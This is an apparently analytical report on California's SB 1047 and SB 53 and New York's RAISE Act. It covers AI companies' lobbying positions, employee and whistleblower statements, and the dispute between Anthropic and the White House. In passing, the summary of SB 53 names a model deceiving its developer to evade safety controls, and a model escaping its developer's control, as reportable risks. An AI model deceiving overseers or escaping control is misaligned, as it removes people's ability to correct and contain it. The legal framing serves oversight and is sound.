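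The letter listed three main benefits of the bill. First, the bill would require every large developer to have a safety protocol and tell the truth about it. Some developers still had no protocol, and nothing stopped the others from making misleading statements about theirs. Second, the bill would make clear that a developer could share responsibility for foreseeable misuse of its model, which would give companies a reason to write protocols that worked. Third, it would encourage companies to invest in the science of reducing risk.

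Amodei also listed the company's remaining concerns. Auditors would check whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and a state agency would write the auditors' rules, so the state might indirectly prescribe safety practices. The attorney general could still seek an injunction before any harm had occurred. Amodei thought these burdens would be manageable if officials used their powers carefully. He did not want to leave the issue to Congress because he expected it to act too late, and he thought serious misuse might be only one to three years away.

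According to Fortune (2024), Anthropic declined to explicitly support or oppose the final bill. It leaned toward the bill only after it had asked for a lighter one and got much of what it wanted, which matters for judging its motives. Still, on the same day that its main competitor asked for the bill's defeat, Anthropic told the governor that a law with audits and liability was probably worth having.

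### OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk

OpenAI's letter to Wiener, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, was almost entirely about who should regulate. OpenAI (2024) supported the goal of developing frontier models safely, but argued that federal agencies with the right expertise should handle weapons risks. It said that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and that engineers and companies might leave California. Kwon did not discuss the protocols or the audits in detail, and did not mention liability.

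The letter named three federal bills that OpenAI had endorsed. One would give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that studied AI risks, formal backing from Congress. The others would expand access to research resources and pay for AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a developer to test or audit anything. OpenAI's alternative to a binding state law was therefore these bills, which required little of it, along with an executive order and voluntary commitments that it said had "reinforced our existing practices".

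Meta objected earlier and more specifically. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, complained in June that the bill required companies to meet "standards that don't exist" and put unrealistic duties on open-source providers. Meta also thought it unfair to hold developers responsible for what other people did with their technology. Calvin replied, as Government Technology reported, that a company that imposed such a severe risk on the public without good reason should be prepared to take responsibility.

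Meta's argument was in line with its commercial interests. OpenAI can cut off a customer who misuses ChatGPT, but Meta cannot recall a copy of Llama that someone has downloaded and altered, so Meta would have had less control than OpenAI over its liability for later misuse. The objection could still be right, and several groups with no stake in Meta's profits shared it.

Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Reuters attributed a similar complaint to Meta. An Assembly analysis cited in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* listed Google as opposed unless the bill was amended, Meta as having concerns, and IBM as fully opposed.

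Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have had to comply, by contrast supported the bill. He wrote on X that it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, because the government regulates other technologies that put the public at risk. His post was much shorter than the other companies' letters and did not discuss any provision. xAI was then trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google, and a law that imposed the same duties on all three would have given it no obvious advantage over them.

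The companies' letters were only part of their lobbying. Transformer found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic each either lobbied against the bill or belonged to trade groups that did. Membership doesn't prove that a company agreed with its trade group on this bill, though the company's dues may have helped pay for the opposition.

### Opposition and support outside the large developers

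The amendments did not satisfy the business groups. In a letter of August 23, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and its allies still objected to "untenable liability risks" and said most of the bill's main problems remained (CCIA 2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a website against the bill, and more than 130 startup founders signed a letter with the startup investor Y Combinator.

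The bill exempted almost every startup, so startups worried mostly about its effect on open-weight models. Many cannot afford to train a large model, so they build on one they can download for free. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that critics feared liability would discourage Meta from releasing such models. Even an exempt startup could then lose the model its product depended on and have to pay a company such as OpenAI for access to another.

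A week before the amendments, Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, raised concerns about open-source development in a letter with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, two organizations that support open AI research. They asked for improvements without rejecting the bill's goals. The $10 million threshold for adapting a model partly addressed their concerns by protecting people who modified open models. It did less for the original developer, who could still be sued if its model materially helped someone cause a critical harm.

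Eight Democratic members of the US House from California asked Newsom to veto the bill. Two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), explained their reasons to the Assembly's speaker after the amendments. They thought the science of testing models was too immature to support such a law. They also feared that the bill would strengthen large AI companies by weakening open-source competition. If only a few companies had to comply, they feared, those companies could gain influence over their regulators. But they liked the whistleblower protections and the new requirement to publish protocols.

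Some small companies supported the bill. Imbue, an AI developer that thought it might one day train a covered model, said the bill struck a fair balance and that careful developers could still compete. Its support is more informative than support from a company far below the threshold, because the fixed costs of compliance would be hardest on a developer that had just crossed it. Notion, whose office software uses other companies' AI models, also urged the legislature to pass the bill.

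The Assembly approved the final bill by 49 votes to 15, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). The Senate then agreed to it by 29 to 9.

### The governor's veto

Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he believed states had a role. His main objection was to the threshold. He wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

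Newsom also thought the bill ignored how people used a model, including whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, yet applied strict standards to basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how their abilities were developing.

The first objection has some merit, since training cost is only a rough guide to danger. But the obvious remedy, covering cheaper models too, would have put compliance costs on the small companies that the threshold protected. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor seemed to think the bill went both too far and not far enough. The California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the veto. Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a lighter bill about transparency.

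### Was the bill a moat?

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Google and Meta objected to it, and Anthropic warmed to it only after it was weakened. These positions don't fit the claim by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator that the bill was an attempt by the leading AI companies to protect themselves from competition. Transformer, which reported the claim, noted that both investors owned stakes in OpenAI.

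This does not refute the moat theory in general, because SB 1047 imposed no direct costs on small rivals. A large company could oppose the bill and still want a rule that applied to companies of every size.

Comparing the bill with Altman's 2023 plan is a better test, because that plan was also meant to spare small developers. Altman wanted safety tests and independent audits for the largest models, and SB 1047 included versions of both. He also wanted an agency that could refuse permission for such models, but the bill left that out. If OpenAI meant what Altman told the Senate, its opposition to a bill that asked for less in this respect is at first hard to explain.

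The best reply is that established companies may want licensing but not liability. With a license, a company knows in advance that it may sell its model, and it can later point out in court that the government approved the model. Licensing also makes newcomers wait for permission. Under SB 1047, a newcomer could start training as soon as it had met the bill's safety requirements, while a developer with hundreds of millions of users had to judge the risks itself and face a lawsuit if it judged badly. The bill therefore exposed established companies to liability without giving them a barrier to entry against new competitors.

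Some of the evidence supports this reply. Meta and the trade groups complained about liability, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told The Markup that liability was what worried the technology companies. But the same companies were not asking for licenses either. IBM had told the Senate in 2023 that a new agency was unnecessary, and Meta's open-weight releases would have been among the first things threatened by a licensing requirement. The reply fits OpenAI best, but OpenAI's letter did not mention liability.

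A second version of the reply is that established companies want federal rather than state rules. A company that sells across the country has good reason to prefer one set of rules to fifty, and Altman had asked for a federal agency from the start. But complying with many state laws is largely a fixed cost, so a large company that wants regulation to hold back competitors should mind differing state laws less than its small rivals do. And if OpenAI still wanted a federal license in August 2024, Kwon's letter arguing for federal regulation would have been a natural place to ask for one. Kwon instead endorsed bills that did not require a license.

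Lofgren and Eshoo's worry suggests a less obvious way the bill could have shielded some companies from competition. If liability had driven open-weight models off the market, companies that keep their models closed, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would have gained customers. This could help explain why Anthropic leaned toward the bill. It makes OpenAI's opposition harder to explain, unless the company expected the bill's costs to exceed what it would gain from losing Meta as a competitor.

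Anthropic's position is the hardest to classify. The bill would have helped Anthropic by making competitors adopt the kind of safety policy it already had, but would also have exposed it to audits and lawsuits. OpenAI and Google had similar policies and would have shared the advantage, yet neither supported the bill. Anthropic's concern about catastrophic risk therefore probably explains more of the difference between the companies' positions than its commercial interest.

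Any employee of OpenAI, Google or Meta who publicly supported SB 1047 was contradicting their employer and, judging by the bill's likely costs, recommending something that would hurt the company's business. Anthropic's employees could support the bill with much less risk of conflict with their employer, although it would have cost Anthropic money too. Current and former employees of several of these companies wrote in support of the bill.

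## California's SB 1047: what company employees said

On September 9, 2024, while Governor Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, more than 110 current and former employees of frontier AI developers published a statement supporting the bill. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, they wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as easier access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They thought it "feasible and appropriate" for developers to test for these risks and adopt reasonable safeguards.

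These people could tell Governor Newsom most about whether the tests were feasible. Meta had complained in June that the bill held companies to standards that did not exist, and few officials could judge whether that was true. People who worked at Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then told Newsom that the companies could do the tests.

The statement shows less clearly what signers thought about liability, probably the most expensive part of the bill for their employers. They endorsed the whole bill, including the lawsuits it would allow, but some may have cared mostly about testing. Others may have wanted the whistleblower protections, which would have helped them personally.

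### Who signed

Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113 signers, and Axios reported around 120. The difference is too small to matter and could come from rounding, late signatures or a different treatment of anonymous signers. After the veto, the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) claimed the support of "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" in their press release *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). That wording overstated the support from current employees, because some signers had already left the companies.

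A more useful figure is the San Francisco Standard's count, reported by Tech.co, of 37 signers who then worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. These employees publicly contradicted their employers by supporting a law that would have cost the companies money. The contradiction was clearest at OpenAI, since Google had said it might accept an amended bill and Meta had raised concerns without formally opposing it. Some of the anonymous signers may have worked at the same companies, so 37 is a minimum.

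If 113 is the full total, the other 76 signers were employees of Anthropic or xAI, former employees, and people who withheld their names. Neither Axios nor Tech.co gives a breakdown, so the number of Anthropic employees could be a handful or several dozen.

Anthropic employees who signed took less of a risk. Their chief executive had already told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and their statement differed from his mainly by leaving out his qualifications. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that staff disagreed with the company's position, although they did contradict TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill and, according to The Nation (2024), counted Anthropic among its members. The signatures are somewhat better evidence that staff would accept a cost to the business, because the bill exposed Anthropic to lawsuits too. One signer, Chris Olah,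 was a co-founder and presumably owned a good deal of the company.

Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal, also signed. His boss, Elon Musk, had already backed the bill, so Keele was agreeing with him, although a company's top lawyer rarely asks for a law that makes the company easier to sue.

### How much signatures reveal about staff opinion

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each employed more than a thousand people in 2024, and Meta employed tens of thousands, so at most about 2% of the staff at any of the three companies signed under their own names.

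More than 2% may have agreed with the statement, since some supporters may not have signed. Suppose that 15 people sign at a company of 1,500. Support is 1% if every supporter signs, 10% if one in ten does, and 50% if one in fifty does. Nobody knows the right ratio for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the signatures give only a minimum for staff support.

The share of safety staff who signed is even less certain. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) contains the only available estimate of a safety team's size, from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and critic of the company. He said that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that only about 16 of them remained in August 2024. His estimate leaves out people who worked on the safety of existing products. The 15 OpenAI signers could have been almost all of those 16 people, but they could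 just as well have been engineers working on ChatGPT.

Employees who didn't sign may have opposed the bill, never heard of the statement, or seen no reason to join a dispute between their employer and a state senator. Others may have been afraid to sign. Google employees had spoken out in 2021 after the leaders of the company's Ethical AI team lost their jobs, according to The Markup. Kokotajlo told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish.

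OpenAI told The Markup that its policy protected employees' rights to raise issues, including with government agencies. That may well be true, but an employee with those rights could still expect campaigning against the company's lobbyists to damage their career.

A few insiders can influence a bill. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its official analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), with a passage from that month's "right to warn" letter. The committee recommended stronger whistleblower protections, and legislators added them. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told The Markup that she helped add them because industry insiders said they felt muzzled by punitive nondisclosure agreements. Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about these protections in their long letters to legislators.

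### The letter from Saunders and Kokotajlo

Two of the September signers, William Saunders and Kokotajlo, had already written to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature on August 22, the day after OpenAI sent its letter opposing the bill. Saunders had led OpenAI's work on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and Kokotajlo had been a governance researcher. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that they had joined OpenAI to help make its systems safe and had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop them "safely, honestly, and responsibly".

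They argued that the public needed accurate information about dangerous systems and could not depend on what companies chose to disclose. They said employees would be the first to know if a developer was doing something seriously unsafe, so the law should protect those who told the state. They also gave reasons to distrust OpenAI, saying it had suffered a major security breach, dismissed a colleague partly for raising security concerns, and allowed the early release of GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures.

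Kokotajlo told The Markup that the release took place in 2022, when Microsoft made an OpenAI model available to a few thousand users in India without approval. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. This is doubtful, because GPT-4 was probably below the bill's computing threshold. The incident better supports his broader claim that a company may ignore its own procedures when money and reputation are at stake.

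OpenAI wanted Congress to act instead of California. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that the federal bills OpenAI mentioned would not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They added that if Congress did pass a serious law, it could override California's. OpenAI had also warned that developers might leave the state. The two researchers answered that the bill covered anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based, and that OpenAI had made the same threat over the EU's AI Act but had not left Europe.

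Their argument about the bill's burden is less convincing. They wrote that developers had already agreed to most of its requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. Fortune (2024) likewise described the bill as adding legal obligations where Google, Meta and OpenAI had made voluntary promises. But nobody could sue over those promises, and a company that intended to keep them could still object to paying damages if a court decided it had fallen short.

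Saunders and Kokotajlo went further and accused OpenAI of objecting in bad faith. They wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it "when actual regulation is on the table". They preferred Anthropic's approach, which was to ask for specific changes and then judge the result. But they disagreed with some of those changes, and on those points they wanted a stricter bill than Anthropic, the most sympathetic of the large developers, did.

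An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider (*Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'*, 2024) that the company strongly disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047", and otherwise only referred the reporter to Kwon's letter to Wiener. This did not rebut Saunders and Kokotajlo, who had been responding to the arguments in that letter. Still, the charge of bad faith goes beyond the evidence. Kwon may really have believed that a state was the wrong body to regulate weapons risks, even though that belief also saved OpenAI money.

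Kokotajlo later gave Goldman a different account of the disagreement. He called OpenAI's opposition, in some sense, "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". He said the plan was for the industry to evaluate long-term risks and make voluntary commitments about what to do when a model became dangerous, and for legislators to use the results as a template. If he is right, safety staff and the company once agreed about regulation, and the company changed its position as a binding law came closer. This is one former employee's recollection, but it fits the change in Altman's public testimony between 2023 and 2025.

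### Are former employees better witnesses?

Former employees no longer depend on a manager's good opinion, but people who left OpenAI used to risk losing their equity if they refused, as Kokotajlo did, to sign a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI told The Markup that it had since removed those terms, so former staff had less to lose by speaking in August and September than in the spring. Any who still held OpenAI shares would have lost money if the bill reduced the company's value, which makes their support for it more credible.

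But former employees are not a random sample of the people who once worked there. Saunders and Kokotajlo left because they distrusted OpenAI, and people who leave for that reason are more likely to want the state to supervise it. The effect can be large. Suppose 20 members of a 30-person safety team support a bill and 10 oppose it. If 12 supporters and two opponents leave, and nobody changes their mind, support is 86% among those who left and 50% among those who stayed, compared with 67% in the original team. An official who heard from only one of these groups would misjudge the original team's support.

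Employees who stay may also change their opinions. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. He therefore found it unsurprising that employees concluded their company winning the race would be good for humanity. Current staff could therefore agree with their employer sincerely, rather than out of fear of retaliation. But former staff also face social pressure, especially if they now work among people who already favor regulation.

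Some former employees also work for competitors. In a later dispute over its corporate structure, OpenAI remarked that some of its former employees were now at Anthropic. The organizers of an open letter in that dispute replied that none of the letter's former OpenAI signers worked there, Fortune reported. SB 1047's supporters, however, included Jan Leike, who had co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future superhuman systems and signed the September statement after moving to Anthropic. Anthropic had some reason to want its rivals to adopt safety policies like its own.

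It is easier to tell whether former employees worked on safety, because their old jobs are often public. After the veto, the bill's sponsors offered journalists interviews with Saunders and with Jeffrey Wu, who had led work at OpenAI on scalable alignment, the problem of supervising models that may become more capable than their supervisors. Both had clearly been safety staff. The sponsors chose people who agreed with them, so we can conclude that some senior safety researchers supported the bill, but we learn little about how many did.

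### Employees who opposed the bill

A few employees of the large developers publicly opposed the bill. By mid-September, *Open Letter*, a petition asking Newsom for a veto, had 228 entries, with four people listed twice. Most signers were startup founders, investors or academics. Five listed OpenAI, Google or Meta as their employer: Lukasz Kaiser of OpenAI's technical staff, a software engineer at Google, and three people at Meta. Yann LeCun of Meta signed as a professor at New York University.

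The signers argued that the bill would stifle open-source AI and discourage investment and small businesses. They said they would welcome evidence-based regulation that made AI concretely safer. None of the five employees added a reason of their own, but a director at IBM, which also opposed the bill, wrote that the bill would probably make AI less safe and less accessible by holding back open innovation. A scientist at the chipmaker NVIDIA thought large companies would find it too risky to release the open-weight models that other researchers relied on.

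LeCun's objection was more basic. Goldman lists him among the researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was still decades away and that fear of it would lead to laws that punished model developers instead of addressing how people used the models. If they were right about the timing, the bill would have burdened developers long before it could prevent the disasters it was aimed at. As with licensing, his view matched Meta's commercial interest.

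Among named employees, supporters of the bill outnumbered opponents by 15 to one at OpenAI and by 19 to one at Google, while Meta had three on each side, excluding LeCun. These ratios don't reliably show what employees as a whole thought, because supporters had organized a statement specifically for employees of frontier developers, whereas the petition for a veto drew mostly on startups and universities. OpenAI employees who agreed with the company also had little reason to sign anything, because Kwon had already argued against the bill in an official company letter.

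## The transparency laws of 2025 in California and New York

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts how California should regulate frontier models. Their June 2025 report favored a "trust but verify" policy. Senator Wiener put some of its recommendations into SB 53, a less demanding bill, which Newsom signed on September 29, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Both laws make large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither requires a license or an outside audit, so supporting them would conflict much less with a company's commercial interests than supporting SB 1047.

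### What SB 53 requires

California's law covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model might, for example, escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon.

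A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. In it, the company explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it uses, how it involves outside testers and how it protects the model from theft. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

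Developers only have to describe whether and how they manage the risks, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains. The state does not decide what a good framework contains, so a company could publish a weak one, follow it and comply with the law.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most reportable incidents involve actual harm. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

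The whistleblower rules protect employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, which roughly describes safety staff. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The rules do not cover a researcher who goes to a newspaper or publicly criticizes the company's lobbying.

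The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Unlike SB 1047, the law creates no new liability for harm that a model causes, as the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* points out.

### How the revenue threshold works

Frontier developers below the $500 million threshold still have to report incidents, follow the whistleblower rules and publish a short report with each new model, but that report covers only basic facts such as the release date, the languages and the intended uses. They do not need a safety framework, and the $1 million penalties do not apply to them.

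The state counts the previous calendar year's revenue and includes affiliates, so a small AI company controlled by a large one is in the upper group. Money from investors doesn't count as revenue, so a startup that raises $2 billion, trains a very powerful model and sells almost nothing is in the lower group, although it can easily afford to write a framework. A software company that earns $10 billion and builds its products on someone else's model is in neither group because it has not trained a frontier model.

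### New York's RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used SB 1047's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a weaker version of the RAISE Act after the technology industry lobbied against the bill. As a compromise, she signed the original bill, and lawmakers agreed to make her changes the following year (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). She signed the original a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws (Axios, 2025, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*). She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026,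 and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Davis Polk).

New York's final law covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state. Its heavier duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the same threshold as in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The final law leaves out the outside audits and whistleblower protection that earlier versions included. It charges large developers a fee to pay for the state's oversight.

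| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
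| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for employees who work on these risks | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Most of the changes to the RAISE Act saved large developers money. The new threshold instead helped smaller companies. A startup that had spent $150 million on computing power but earned only $50 million would have faced every duty in the original bill. The sponsors said in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that the law had passed despite millions of dollars in lobbying by big technology firms. It is harder to establish which developer asked for which change.

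### What the companies said about SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three days after Wiener amended it. The amendments removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped whistleblower protection for contractors.

SB 53 gave developers 15 days to report incidents and excluded contractors from its whistleblower protection, both of which Anthropic had requested for SB 1047 without success. But it left out the most expensive part of Anthropic's 2024 proposal, shared liability for developers with weak safety protocols. Anthropic therefore endorsed a law that would cost it less than the one it had proposed.

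In a letter to Newsom on August 11, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the EU code and had already committed to testing with the federal government, so it would have had to do almost nothing more to comply.

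Lehane's complaint about duplication was reasonable, since the EU code contained similar requirements. But companies send their safety plans to the EU's regulators privately, while SB 53 requires them to publish theirs. A federal testing agreement might also cover much less than the state law. The one Lehane described was for testing abilities relevant to national security, and he did not say it would have to include incident reports or whistleblower protection.

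Lehane's letter also urged California to exempt smaller developers from requirements that "larger companies are in a better position to bear". A company that wanted regulation to keep out smaller competitors would have no reason to ask for this. OpenAI seems to have been trying to reduce its own obligations, and it was content for its small rivals to have fewer too.

The legislature accepted a small part of the idea. State officials may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict. Fortune (2025) reported that after Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI, which had not endorsed it, said it was pleased that California had created a path toward "harmonization with the federal government". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later wrote that the company "did not oppose SB53". That may be true of its formal position,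 but Lehane's proposal would have released the company from most of the bill.

Meta called the signed law "a positive step", but this is little evidence of whether it wanted the bill to pass. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, described Anthropic as the only major AI lab to back SB 53, so Google apparently didn't support it either.

Three trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it: the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. Anthropic was reportedly a member of TechNet in 2024.

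One of the trade groups' objections was that SB 53 spared small developers. This fits the moat theory, because they were in effect asking for the law to cover more small companies. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small company could build a powerful and potentially risky model. However, Newsom's expert group had also warned against thresholds based on a company's size. The trade groups wanted 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, which would have helped large developers most because only they could be fined. They may have been looking for any argument that would weaken or stop the bill.

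### Was endorsing SB 53 a sacrifice?

According to the findings in SB 53, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic (2025) likewise wrote that the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. The paperwork was little extra work for these companies. The greater burden was that they could no longer quietly abandon a promise in their framework or ignore it when a release was late.

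Even a $1 million penalty was small for Anthropic. It equaled about 75 minutes of revenue in October 2025, when the company was bringing in about $7 billion a year, according to its chief executive. Several violations would cost more, and the publicity might do more damage than the fines. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company can violate a long, specific framework in more ways than a vague one.

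Anthropic was open about wanting the law to bind its competitors. It argued that without the law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Suppose two developers each spend a month checking a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. If one stops, it can sell its next model a month sooner, and the other must follow or lose customers. A rule that applies to both would let each keep checking without losing customers to the other.

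Such a rule serves both safety and Anthropic's commercial interest, so the endorsement was both a small sacrifice and a way to constrain rivals. But SB 53 constrains other large developers more than newcomers, and even those large developers only loosely. A competitor can still shorten its safety checks from a month to a week if it changes its framework and publishes the reason.

Anthropic's requests beyond the bill are better evidence of its motives. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, and regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed. Both would have constrained Anthropic too. But in its endorsement, Anthropic did not ask legislators to restore the audits they had just removed, although in 2024 it had said that a bill with yearly audits was probably worth having. Safety staff who wanted outsiders to check the company's claims would have had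 reason to ask for more than their employer did.

### Sacks and Amodei

In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes Sacks's claim that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

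Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that it made no sense for Anthropic to harm startups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He preferred a federal standard but did not think the country could wait for Congress.

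Amodei slightly overstated the exemption, since smaller frontier developers still have some duties, but he was right about its main effect. Most startups do not train frontier models, so SB 53 costs them nothing directly. The few that train them have light duties until their revenue passes $500 million. The argument that SB 53 harms startups is therefore weak.

Sacks's argument is stronger when applied to state laws in general. Earlier in 2025 Anthropic had opposed a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years. The proposal's defeat left states free to pass laws without revenue thresholds, and a startup that sells nationally might have to follow many of them. The exemption in SB 53 would not protect it from other states' laws. Amodei's better answer was that the proposal would have blocked state action without offering a federal alternative. It is also hard to hold Anthropic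 "principally responsible" when the Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1 and New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act three months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

Amodei's point about customers is weaker than he suggested, because a company can value thousands of startups as customers and still want to hold back the few that might become competitors. He also told KQED, in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it, so the exemption may have been partly a defense against the accusation that Sacks made anyway.

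Anthropic later hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of Newsom's expert group, as its chief global affairs officer. Such moves often raise concerns about regulatory capture. But the group's report cautioned against the thresholds based on company size that Anthropic favored, so it is poor evidence that Cuéllar was helping a future employer.

As with SB 1047, OpenAI and Google would have shared any advantage for large developers, yet neither endorsed the bill. Anthropic's endorsement also carried a commercial risk unrelated to compliance. The company had a $200 million federal defense agreement and was trying to sell to other agencies while arguing with the White House. Axios' *New AI battle* noted that Anthropic's stance might help it recruit safety-minded researchers but would not help it in Trump's Washington. Anthropic gains something from its reputation for caution,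 but the evidence better fits a company that wanted its competitors held to its own standards than one trying to shut out startups.

Sacks did not let the matter rest. In August 2026 he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers, as reported by Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*

### The subpoena dispute at OpenAI

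The best-known staff statement from the SB 53 dispute came after the bill had become law and concerned OpenAI's conduct. On October 10, 2025, Nathan Calvin accused the company of using a lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Calvin, who had previously worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors, was general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit that had sponsored SB 53 and had three full-time employees.

In August, while legislators were still debating the bill, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI for documents. Encode received one too. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk over its plan to become a more conventional company. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode, and Encode refused to hand over any documents, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's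 AI safety law*.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded on X in a personal capacity. He said he was writing "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career" and that "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but thought OpenAI could have engaged productively with SB 53 and should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

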